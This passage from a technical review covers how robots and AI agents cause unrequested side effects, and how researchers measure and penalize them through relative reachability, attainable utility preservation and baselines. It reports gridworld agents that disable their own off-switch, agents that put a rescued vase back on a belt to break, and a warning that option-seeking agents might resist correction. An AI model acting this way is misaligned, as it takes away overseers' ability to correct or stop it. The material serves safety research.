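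On the table, the user could combine *dont-disturb* for "x is upright" with *restore* for "x is at position p". The robot may then slide the vase aside to make room, but has to keep it upright and slide it back afterwards. If the vase occupies the mug's only possible place on the tray, the robot delivers the mug and leaves the vase standing somewhere else. This resolves the earlier case in which a strict leave-unchanged reading made the task impossible. (The formal definition of *restore* excuses the robot only if the goal logically rules out the vase's old position, which takes a rule that two objects can't share a place. Weld and Etzioni's planning procedure is more lenient and abandons any clean-up it can't achieve.)

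The priority order matters. If *dont-disturb* applied to all positions instead of *restore*, the robot could never lift the mug, because the mug has a position too.

That procedure finds a plan for the goal, then adds actions to clean up. If the plan breaks something the robot can't repair, the clean-up fails, even if a different plan would have broken nothing. Weld and Etzioni say that this never happened in the cases they investigated, and suggest that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. A program can compress a file again after printing it, but a robot can't repair a smashed vase, so anything fragile needs a *dont-disturb* condition. The procedure could try other plans whenever the clean-up fails, but in the worst case it would have to search through all of them.

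Some tasks also require damage. Making an omelette means breaking eggs, and Weld and Etzioni ask how many eggs to break. They suggest a further condition that the robot use as little of a resource as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least may again mean examining every plan.

Someone also has to write the conditions. If a vase appears in neither the goal nor any condition, a plan may still move or break it, as in STRIPS. A condition that all upright objects stay upright protects vases the user never thought of, but it doesn't keep the floor dry or prevent the robot from sliding an heirloom it shouldn't touch.

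Weld and Etzioni say that the assumption of a static world is one of the most important to relax. They don't want the robot to tidy up after other people. As long as the robot is the only cause of change, it won't have to, because it caused every difference between the final state and W₀. But if the owner moves the vase to the windowsill while the robot is fetching the mug, the *restore* condition, applied literally, requires the robot to carry the vase back.

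## What side effects follow when hidden regions are treated as free?

A goal image that masks out everything except the mug has no *dont-disturb* or *restore* conditions to protect the vase. Even so, a robot that moves competently will usually harm the vase only if the vase is in the way or useful.

### Indifference, use and trade-off

The simplest side effects come from indifference. In the earlier examples, the arm sweeps the vase aside because that is the quickest way to the tray. The robot would do just as well on an empty table, so putting the vase on a shelf beforehand removes the danger.

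Keeping the vase on a shelf protects it less if the robot can use it to reach the goal. Suppose the tray slopes a little and the mug slides off whenever the gripper lets go. A heavy vase laid across the low end would stop the mug, so the robot has a reason to fetch the vase from wherever it stands. Even without any concept of a tool, a planner that scores enough random action sequences may find one in which the mug comes to rest against the vase, and that sequence has a lower goal cost than those in which the mug slides off.

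In a trade-off, the mug and the vase compete for something, such as space. Suppose the vase takes up part of the tray, and the robot can place the mug exactly where the goal image shows it only by pushing the vase over the edge. Otherwise, the mug ends up 3 millimetres away. An objective that covers only the mug favours pushing the vase off, even though the user would never notice the difference in the mug's position.

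The weight the robot's objective must give the vase to protect it differs between these cases. In the indifference case, any weight above zero would be enough if only the final picture counts. In the trade-off, the weight has to exceed the value of 3 millimetres of accuracy. If the robot can keep the mug on the tray only by using the vase, the weight has to be large enough to make failing the task the better option.

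### Why unrequested changes tend to be bad

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such disruption. A footnote relates this to the frame problem. The paper warns that such a robot might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task, which covers both damage the robot is indifferent to and damage it accepts in exchange for doing the task better.

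This shows only that the robot will change things, and a change could be an improvement. They expect harm because the present state of a room may reflect what people want. If the owner chose one of ten possible places for the vase, the owner probably thinks the other nine are no better. Side effects should therefore be bad on average.

The argument depends on somebody having arranged the scene. It is strong for a vase on a dining table, but weaker after a party, when the vase stands wherever a guest pushed it. It also depends on the robot's changes being unrelated to what people want. This fits a planner that puts zero weight on the vase better than a policy trained on recordings of people tidying up, because the policy's unrequested changes are at least ones that people often make. Breakage is a clearer case, since hardly anyone wants a broken vase, wherever it stood before.

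### When an objective omits something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a stronger result under stricter assumptions. Their model describes the world by L attributes, each of them a number, and makes these assumptions:

- The human's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. At the limit, more of one thing therefore means less of another.
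- Every attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's objective rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.
- The robot keeps improving its objective until it gets as high as it can.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. A state in which the vase's condition is still above its minimum can't be final, because making the vase slightly worse would leave room under the constraint to improve one of the mentioned attributes, which would raise the objective.

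The human may still be better off overall. The main theorem therefore also requires that, for every level u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The human's utility then eventually ends up at or below any level u we pick, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

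The proof starts from the set of acceptable states, those with a utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest value of the objective. From that state, the robot can still give up a little of an omitted attribute to gain a little of a mentioned one. The objective can therefore go higher than it does in any acceptable state, and a robot that keeps improving it will end up in an unacceptable one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness some incomplete objectives no longer guarantee harm.

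Here is a small example. Let m be the quality of the mug's placement and v the condition of the vase, with m + v ≤ 10 and

U = −e^(−m) − e^(−v)

More of either always helps, but by less and less. Both start at 5, and the robot's objective mentions only m.

| Lowest possible v | Final m | Final v | Utility at the start | Utility at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −0.013 | −1.0 |
| −3 | 13 | −3 | −0.013 | −20.1 |
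| −5 | 15 | −5 | −0.013 | −148.4 |

Placing the mug better adds less than 0.007 to the utility in every row, since only e^(−5) ≈ 0.0067 was left to gain. The loss depends on how much worse the vase's state can get. If the robot had to hold v at 5, m couldn't rise either, and the user would lose nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the omitted attributes stay fixed and the objective values the others as the human does, every gain for the robot is also a gain for the human.

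A tabletop robot meets these assumptions only partly. The form of C means that any harm to the vase must free up something useful for placing the mug. That is plausible if they share a small tray or the robot is in a hurry, but a vase in the far corner doesn't compete with the mug for anything. The mug's placement also can't improve once it is exactly right, and most success tests are satisfied slightly before then. After that point, further damage to the vase gains nothing and the proof no longer holds. The possible harm also depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. A plastic pot can't do much worse than tip over, but a vase of water above a power strip could do far more damage.

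A robot that clears tables all day and earns reward for how many mugs it clears per hour comes closer to the model, because it could always be a little faster and being careful takes time.

### What a success rate leaves out

Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, point out that BEHAVIOR-1K, a large set of simulated household tasks, scores only the final states of the target objects. A robot that drops the chopping board or the knife while slicing vegetables loses no points. Similarly, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) counts an object as placed if it rests stably on the right surface and the gripper has let go. If that surface is a plate, the robot must also not have knocked the plate over. These placement criteria cover the plate because it is part of the task, but they include no condition for a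 vase standing next to it.

A run can therefore count as a success even if it breaks the vase. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (Ni, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a simulated robot disturbed other objects while completing its task. The robot had to fetch an object and carry it to another place in a room. It had a depth camera, and its goal consisted only of coordinates for that object. It succeeded in 82.7% of episodes, but in only 35.5% without disturbing anything else, so 57% of its successes involved a disturbance. In one example, an earlier version of the system pushed a toaster and a coffee maker off the counter before delivering a pot to the dining table.

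### Counting the disturbed objects

Recent measurements mostly concern vision-language-action models, policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. An instruction such as "put the apple on the plate" resembles a heavily masked goal image because it leaves everything except the apple and the plate unspecified.

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) tested three such policies on 80 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. Its cluttered scenes had 6 to 15 obstacles in the space a successful arm would normally move through. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to existing simulated tasks, ran 24 policies, and filmed 40 runs of a real arm. Rasouli and colleagues reran the two best policies from a BEHAVIOR-1K competition on 20 of its tasks.

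| Tests | Another object counts as disturbed if it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, cluttered scenes | moves over 1 cm or turns over about 6° | 27–37% of runs |
| Li and colleagues, clean scenes | moves over 1 cm or turns over about 6° | 3% of runs |
| Fan and colleagues, simulated tabletops | moves over 5 mm | 9.7% of runs |
| Fan and colleagues, simulated kitchens | moves over 5 mm | 4.7% of runs |
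| Fan and colleagues, real arm | visibly moves or tips | 5 of 40 runs |
| Rasouli and colleagues | falls or moves over 10 cm | 0.31–0.35 times per task |

The thresholds differ too much to rank the rows. For example, a 7-centimetre shove counts in every row except the last. Rasouli and colleagues also check only objects that the task involves, such as the chopping board, so they wouldn't count damage to a decorative vase. Their two policies achieved only 26% and 19% of the subgoals on average, and a robot that often fails to pick objects up has fewer opportunities to break them.

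The *RoboPRO* results suggest that some of these disturbances have a cause other than what the instructions left out. Every demonstration there came from a motion planner that avoids collisions, so a policy that faithfully followed the demonstrations wherever the instructions were incomplete would not touch the obstacles. The trained policies hit them anyway, perhaps because they misjudged distances or strayed from the recorded paths.

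Li and colleagues also retrained their best policy on different demonstrations and tested it on 12 tasks. In cluttered scenes, it succeeded in 24% of runs after training only on clean scenes, and in 55% after training on cluttered ones. But the share of successful runs that involved a collision barely changed, from 34% to 31%.

*SafeVLA-Bench* offers better evidence of indifference. Fan and colleagues ran one policy eight times from each of 200 starting states. It completed the task in 1,577 of the 1,600 runs, but 202 of those successes broke a safety rule, almost always by moving another object more than 5 millimetres. In one task, lifting a bowl off a small dish, 19 of the 20 starting states led to both safe and unsafe successes. The policy could therefore do the task without disturbing other objects, but the success test counted both kinds of run as successes. They then trained the policy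 further on pairs of such runs, marking the safe one as better. On new starting states, successful but unsafe runs fell from 14.5% to 8.2% of all runs, while the success rate fell only from 99.5% to 98.7%.

Their headline figure is that the fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18% to 28% of runs, but "unsafe" there includes excessive force, tilting a held object and the arm hitting itself. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) also covers more hazards than moved objects, and reports that between 12.5% and 37.5% of successes were unsafe, depending on the policy. On Fan and colleagues' real arm, four of the five disturbances happened in failed runs, so only one happened in a run counted as a success.

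*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) simulates damage from force, heat and liquids. An off-the-shelf policy opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but did so without damage in only 4%. Damage to the robot and the microwave also counts, so this result doesn't measure harm to things the instruction left out.

Their test on a real arm is more relevant. They trained two policies in simulation to put a cereal box on a shelf and to pour water, working from lists of object positions instead of images. One learned from people who had received no feedback about damage. The other learned from a larger pool of demonstrations, minus the episodes that caused damage. Each policy made 20 runs on the real arm:

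| Demonstrations | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback about damage | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Damaging episodes removed | 75% | 65% | 15% |

Unsafe behaviour included toppling fragile objects and spilling water on a laptop. The tasks were the same for both policies, and only the recordings differed. Each policy treated the laptop roughly as its demonstrators had, as the fill-in reading predicts. Twenty runs is a small sample, but a difference of 15 unsafe runs to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

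### Would hiding the vase make things worse?

None of the studies reviewed here varies a goal mask while measuring disturbance, so the closest evidence comes from changing the reward. Ni and colleagues trained a second version of their robot that, after an initial phase, lost reward for moving other objects away from their starting positions. It succeeded in 80.1% of episodes, and in 46.5% it succeeded without a disturbance, up from 35.5%. Including the other objects in the objective therefore helped, but 42% of the successes still disturbed something. Balaji and colleagues found a much larger effect in a simulated plate-placing task, where a penalty for damage raised safe completions from almost none to over 80%, though damage to the plate itself also counted.

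A direct test would run a robot from the same starting scenes under two conditions, each with a goal image edited from the current view. One image would show the vase where it stands, and the other would mask it. How often the robot disturbs the visible vase would measure its clumsiness, and any increase when the vase is masked would be the effect of the mask. The experimenters would score the mug separately. They would need about 200 runs per condition to reliably detect a rise in the disturbance rate from 10% to 20%.

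Testing the vase in different positions would help separate the ways the robot might disturb it. The vase could stand in the arm's path, share a crowded tray with the mug, or stand out of the way on a table where the mug tends to slide. If the robot disturbed the out-of-the-way vase more often when it was hidden, that would be evidence that the robot was using the vase. None of these studies measures such use. The closest example is a picture in *RoboPRO* of a robot that has put an apple on an obstacle instead of the table, but that was a mistake. The test would also need repeating for planners, policies trained with a masked reward, and masked imitation, because they treat hidden regions differently.

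### Software agents with missing constraints

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on language-model agents that work with files and software tools. Each of its 48 tasks has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The experiment tested five models, each with four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. Every run had to satisfy the constraints of the complete version, including any that the agent never received.

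| Constraints | Task completed | Constraints obeyed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Across the ambiguous and missing versions, completion fell by an average of 2.1 percentage points and compliance by 73.0. Someone who measured only completion would have seen almost no change. When goals were unclear, completion fell by 57.2 points, but most runs still obeyed the constraints.

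The lesson about measurement carries over to robots, since a test that covers only the specified part can't detect what happens to the rest. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because Huang and colleagues deliberately supplied tools that broke the constraints, for instance by reading protected information, and agents that asked for clarification got no reply. Many of the constraints were also permissions, which an agent can't work out by looking at a file, whereas a robot could in principle learn from a camera image that a vase is fragile. Finally, a violation need not be a side effect in the sense of a changed scene, since reading a forbidden file leaves it unchanged.

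A robot working at a table is also more likely than a software agent to fail its task because of a side effect. An agent that reads a forbidden file can still write a perfect report, but an arm that hits a vase may drop the mug it is carrying. In *RoboPRO*, clutter lowered the ordinary success rate by 9 to 13 points, partly through collisions, so a robot's success rate can reflect some of the damage without showing its cause.

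## Can "leave everything else unchanged" be made precise?

For a list of object positions, the leave-unchanged reading fits on one line: (1 − m)·s = (1 − m)·s₀. The obvious counterpart for a robot with a camera is a penalty on any difference from the starting image in the hidden region:

penalty = Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) · |xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the current value of pixel i, x₀,ᵢ is its value at the start, and mᵢ is 0 where the goal is hidden. Nobody has to list the objects in the scene, so the penalty also covers objects nobody thought of, such as a vase. But it also penalizes many harmless changes.

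### Comparing pictures

The robot's own arm and its shadow can add more to this sum than a toppled vase does, just as they can in a whole-image goal cost. An engineer could leave the arm's pixels out of the sum, or compare the images only once the arm is back in its starting pose. The second option also removes the effect of the arm's shadow, but the mug's shadow still adds to the sum because it has moved with the mug.

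The patch of table that the mug used to cover is harder to handle. Chatterjee and colleagues exempted it from their penalty, but the robot could then push the vase into the gap without being penalized. The starting image can't serve as a better reference because the mug covered that patch.

Or suppose the mug starts inside a box with a lid. The robot has to lift the lid, so a penalty for changes at every step penalizes every plan that works. If the penalty applies only to the final image, the robot can lift the lid and avoid the penalty by putting it back. But if the mug was propping the lid open, removing the mug closes the lid, which is the ramification problem again.

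*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested roughly this kind of penalty in SafeLife, a simulated world made of coloured cells instead of camera images. The agent earned reward for jobs such as building grey patterns, and the paper measured the damage to green patterns, which did not affect the reward. In three tasks where nothing changed unless the agent acted, penalizing every cell that differed from the start kept the damage low, though the agent earned less reward than with a more elaborate penalty described below. In a fourth task, where yellow cells kept appearing at random, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

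### Comparing features

Many planners compare numerical descriptions of patches instead of pixels. This may help with shadows, but the descriptions can change even where the pixels don't. Yin and colleagues found this while building DDP-WM, the planner with the difference mask in its goal cost. Their image encoder, DINOv2, uses self-attention, so its description of each patch depends on all the other patches. When an object moves, the descriptions of background patches shift slightly.

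They analysed these shifts in simulated images of the block-pushing task and found that a few directions account for most of the variation. Ignoring the shifts hurts planning, as success fell from 98% to 70% when the model copied the background descriptions forward. Ordinary prediction error doesn't explain the drop. After five steps the copying version got 427 pixels wrong, more than the full model's 361 but fewer than the 524 of the older DINO-WM, which succeeded 90% of the time. When Yin and colleagues varied the planned actions slightly, the copying version's goal cost jumped erratically, while the full model's sloped smoothly towards one minimum.

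A penalty on features would therefore count against moving the mug, the one thing the user asked for. Suppose the move shifts 240 background patches by 0.02 each, and toppling the vase changes 4 patches by 1 each. Moving the mug without disturbing anything else incurs a penalty of 240 × 0.02 = 4.8, and toppling the vase adds only 4. If an engineer raises the weight of the penalty enough to protect the vase, the robot may score best by leaving the mug where it is. Squaring the differences would reduce the 4.8 to about 0.1, but the planner in DDP-WM already used squared differences and still did much worse when its model left out the shift.

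A better reference is an edited goal image that shows the mug in its new place and everything else as it was. The encoding of that image already includes the shift, so a careful delivery receives only a small penalty if the arm is also where the image shows it. However, the robot needs the complete edited image, so the user can't crop or black out the rest of the scene.

Someone also has to decide which differences matter. Naiff and Goel (2023) discuss an extreme example in *Low-impact agency*, a review of proposals for limiting an AI system's effects. If a system measured its impact by how much mass it displaced, slightly disturbing the planets' orbits over a billion years would count for more than killing everyone on Earth. Counting changed patches is a milder form of the same mistake, because a rustling curtain can change more patches than a broken vase.

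### Unchanged compared with what?

Amodei and colleagues name the choice of baseline as one of the challenges in limiting side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat it separately from the question of how to measure change. In their setup, the robot's total reward at each step is

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

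where r is the task reward, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally, β is high enough to make a detour around the vase worthwhile but low enough to let the robot break eggs for an omelette. They compare three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the robot began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the robot had done nothing since the start.
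- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the robot had done nothing in place of its last action.

Suppose the vase starts 40 centimetres from the left edge of the table, and the robot slides it 10 centimetres to the right to get the mug past. Then the owner slides it another 20 centimetres to the right to make room for a book, as they would have done without the robot. The vase is now at 70 centimetres. If d is the distance the vase has moved, the baselines disagree about what the robot should do next:

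| Baseline | Position of the vase in the baseline | What the penalty favours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 40 cm | pushing it back 30 cm, which undoes the owner's change too |
| Inaction | 60 cm | pushing it back 10 cm, which undoes only the robot's change |
| Stepwise inaction | 70 cm | leaving it alone |

Sixty centimetres is probably right if the owner only wanted 20 centimetres of space for the book. But if the owner saw where the robot had left the vase and chose the new spot deliberately, 70 centimetres is right. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, describe each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to be well arranged. It may start that way, it may become so if the robot doesn't interfere, or people may keep rearranging it in response to the robot. The robot can't determine from a masked goal image which of these is true.

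### Interference and offsetting

Undoing the owner's change is an example of interference, where the robot prevents or reverses changes that it didn't cause. To test for this, Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. They scaled scores so that the desired behaviour gets 1 and the undesired behaviour gets 0. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline and either of the two measures of change they favour (described below), the agent took the sushi off the belt and scored 0.

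In another of their gridworlds, a vase sits on the belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent is rewarded for taking the vase off. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so the agent keeps being penalized for as long as the vase is intact. With some measures, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. It scored 0 again, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. In both worlds, using the wrong baseline was worse than not trying to limit side effects.

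The stepwise baseline avoids both problems because it counts each change once, when the robot makes it. But some offsetting is useful. Naiff and Goel mention a robot that opens a door to fetch the groceries and should close it before leaving. In the vase example, the stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the 10-centimetre push and would penalize it again for pushing the vase back. As a compromise, Naiff and Goel suggest comparing each short stretch of planned actions with doing nothing over the same stretch. The robot would then tidy up after itself within a task, but wouldn't reverse old changes that people may now rely on.

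Delayed damage is another difficulty. If the robot puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact after that step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two imagined futures, one in which the robot takes its latest action and then does nothing, and one in which it skips that action and does nothing afterwards.

The meaning of "doing nothing" also matters. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so the car is not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. A robot arm carrying a vase has a similar problem if "doing nothing" means cutting the power and the gripper then opens. The vase breaks in the baseline too, so the robot could throw it on the floor without penalty.

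### Measuring what can still happen

A distance in centimetres treats sliding a vase across the table as worse than knocking it over on the spot. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure which states the agent can still reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[ γ^N ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y when the agent follows policy π, and γ is a discount of at most 1. With γ = 1, this is simply the highest probability of ever getting there.

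The simplest penalty of this kind is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability averages the loss over all states instead:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max( R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0 )

Here |S| is the number of possible states. Suppose the mug can stand in ten places, and each of two vases can stand in ten places or be permanently broken, which makes 10 × 11 × 11 = 1,210 states. With γ = 1, sliding a vase incurs no penalty because the robot can slide it back. Breaking one vase leaves 110 states reachable, for a penalty of 1,100/1,210 ≈ 0.91. Breaking the other leaves 10 but adds only 100/1,210 ≈ 0.08. The penalty grows with the damage, but it protects the second vase much less than the first. Krakovna and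 colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, possibly based on human feedback.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things that somebody might want. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of kind i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Turner and colleagues define

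penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, each worth 0.9 if the robot does nothing, and one of them requires an intact vase. Sweeping the vase aside and breaking it reduces that one to 0. With their default λ of 0.67, the sweep costs 0.67 × 0.9 / 2.7 ≈ 0.22. In the earlier example, going around the vase took 25 steps instead of 20. With a reward of 1 for the mug and their discount of 0.996 per step, the delay costs only about 0.02, so the detour is better.

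Taking the absolute value penalizes the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage that.

Neither measure quite matches the "leave everything else unchanged" reading. Relative reachability with γ = 1 lets the robot leave an intact vase in any corner of the room as long as the robot could put it back. That is closer to "keep everything recoverable", and a user who wanted the vase behind the tray might still be annoyed.

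### The gridworld results

Krakovna and colleagues also tested a box that the agent has to push out of its way, either into a corner or, by a slightly longer route, to a spot where it can still be moved. The simple penalty for making the baseline state unreachable scored 0 with every baseline, because pushing the box in either direction brought the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1. With the stepwise baseline, these two measures did well in all three worlds.

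Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. Here is what happened with different versions of the penalty:

| Version | What the agent still did wrong |
|---|---|
| No penalty | cornered the crate, bumped the person, disabled the switch |
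| AUP with the stepwise baseline | nothing |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | disabled the switch, blocked the pallet |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | put the vase back on the belt |
| AUP penalizing only losses | disabled the switch |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, only losses) | disabled the switch, put the vase back on the belt |

The auxiliary rewards were random numbers unrelated to crates or vases, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues suggest that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. They also expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the same design choices as AUP, so the table is better evidence about baselines than about which measure is better.

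These worlds have very few states, and the researchers designed them to expose particular failures. All the agents in the table except the one with no penalty planned with perfect models, and Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each world using a score hidden from the agent. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which means a million pairs for the earlier example with 1,000 arrangements and makes it infeasible for camera images.

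### AUP in a larger world

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the world of coloured cells, says that both measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. A year later, Turner and colleagues tried AUP in that world, which has billions of possible states. Their agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress its view of 25 × 25 cells into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward.

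| Task | Damage with AUP, compared with no penalty | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28% | higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The simple penalty on changed cells prevented damage better than AUP in the second and third tasks. That isn't surprising, because the researchers measured damage by how far the green cells differed from how they would have been without the agent, and in a still world the simple penalty measures nearly the same thing. AUP's advantage is clearest in the last row, where the world keeps changing and the simple penalty usually left the agent with no reward.

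These tests used the same worlds the agents had trained in. The agents tended to do more damage as the number of training worlds grew, but still less than agents without the penalty. A large enough λ made the agent stop moving. The results suggest that a robot might not need a long list of auxiliary goals, but a grid of coloured cells is much easier to compress usefully than a video of a kitchen.

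### When the rest of the goal arrives later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, offer a reason for keeping options open. Suppose the user hides the vase because they haven't yet decided where it should go, and will tell the robot later. If the chance of hearing the full objective is p at every step, they prove that the best behaviour until then maximizes

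R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[ R(s) ] + p · E[ V*_R(s) ]

with future steps discounted by (1 − p)γ, where γ is the usual discount. The averages run over all the objectives the user might have, and V*_R(s) is the most reward the robot could still collect from state s if R turned out to be the right one. The robot therefore balances doing well on average now against being able to do well later.

Suppose the vase is equally likely to belong behind the tray, on the windowsill or in the bin, and meeting the full objective is worth 10. The robot can put an intact vase in any of the three places, so E[V*] is 10. If the vase is broken, the robot can meet the objective only if the vase belongs in the bin, so E[V*] is about 3.3. If p is 0.1, breaking the vase lowers R′ by 0.1 × 6.7 = 0.67 at every step until the user decides. Sliding the vase a little to one side would lower R′ by much less, since the robot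 could still easily carry it to any of the three places.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the robot sees all of them completely.
- The user reveals the whole objective at once, and the robot learns nothing about it beforehand.
- The timing doesn't depend on what the robot does.
- The robot starts with the correct probabilities for what the user might want.

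The timing assumption fits a household badly, because an owner who sees the arm heading for the vase will shout at that moment. The probabilities are also hard to provide, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If none of the possible objectives involves the vase, the robot has no reason under the theorem to spare it. And if the full objective never arrives, the best the robot can do is maximize the average reward, so it will spare the vase only if sparing it gives a higher average.

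They tested AUP on 1,000 random objectives, each revealed after ten steps. In the world with the crate, it did better than an agent without a penalty on 78% of them. In the world with the pacing person, it did better on only 49%, and they don't know why the results differ. The average gain there was still slightly positive (1.22), though the median was −0.03. Random objectives should suit a method that uses random auxiliary rewards, so the 49% is a little disappointing.

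They haven't derived AUP or any other existing penalty from the theorem, and they call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science". They also warn that a robot that tries to keep its own options open might prevent people from correcting it.

### Whose options?

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the robot can still do. A tall robot could put the vase on a shelf too high for its owner and lose almost none of its own abilities, because it can still reach the vase.

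Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, argue that what matters is how a change affects others. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to avoid it, and an effect that helps one person may harm another. Their agent receives an extra reward at the end of its task:

γ · α · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)

Here s′ is the final state, each V gives the reward that someone else could collect from s′ onward, P(V) is the probability that V correctly describes that person's interests, and α sets how much weight the agent gives to other people's reward.

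In one gridworld experiment, two agents work at the same time, and both need the only key to a factory to make a box. The researchers gave the first agent a share α of the second one's reward:

| Weight on the other agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 |

An agent that gives no weight to the other agent's score walks off with the key. Returning the key loses it 1 point and saves the other agent 90, so it returns the key if it gives the other's score any weight above 1/90 ≈ 0.011. With a weight above 1, it lets the other agent go first.

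This approach can also make the robot too helpful, because rewarding it for improving other people's prospects gives it a reason to rearrange the hidden part of the table whenever it thinks somebody would benefit. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a cautious version that replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), so improvements over the starting state earn no extra reward. In their example, several agents take turns playing with a doll. The original version moves the doll closer to most of them, while the cautious version leaves it in place because moving it would make things worse for one agent. Even the cautious version may let the robot harm somebody if it does enough good to make up for it.

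The objection is a good one, but it makes the problem harder, because the robot now needs to know who will use the room next and what they will want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't address how to estimate this realistically, and they note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. Without such information, preserving the robot's own options is a rough substitute. It works reasonably well for a smashed vase, which nobody can use, but badly for a vase on a high shelf that only the robot can reach.

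### Robots with cameras

Recent work on vision-based robots has mostly penalized specific hazards directly. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), *SafeVLA* trains a policy to maximize task reward while keeping the expected total of each safety cost within a limit. An engineer chooses the costs and limits, much as Weld and Etzioni's user had to write the conditions.

*SafeDojo* (2026) does the training inside a learned video model, so no real robot has to hit anything. The model predicts what the camera would see after a sequence of actions. One network judges from the predicted frames whether the task is going well, and another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost c of a run is the average over its 16 riskiest steps. Training scores each run by

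task advantage − η · cost advantage

where an advantage is how far the run lies above the average of its group of 16, in standard deviations. The system adjusts η itself, raising it by 0.05 × (average c − 0.2) after each group, or lowering it if the average is below the budget of 0.2. An engineer therefore sets a tolerable level of risk instead of guessing a value for β.

In simulated tasks with obstacles near the target, this raised the share of runs that succeeded without a collision by 8.25 percentage points over the strongest alternative. With obstacles further away along the arm's path, which it hadn't trained on, it did only about as well as the best method that doesn't use a world model. It had the best average results on five tasks with a real arm.

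Avoiding contact is different from avoiding change, though. A robot is penalized for brushing against a vase without moving it, but may not be penalized for pulling the tablecloth out from under it. The contact predictor learned from 1,500 simulated runs per group of tasks, half of them with collisions, so the simulator's labels determine what counts as an obstacle.

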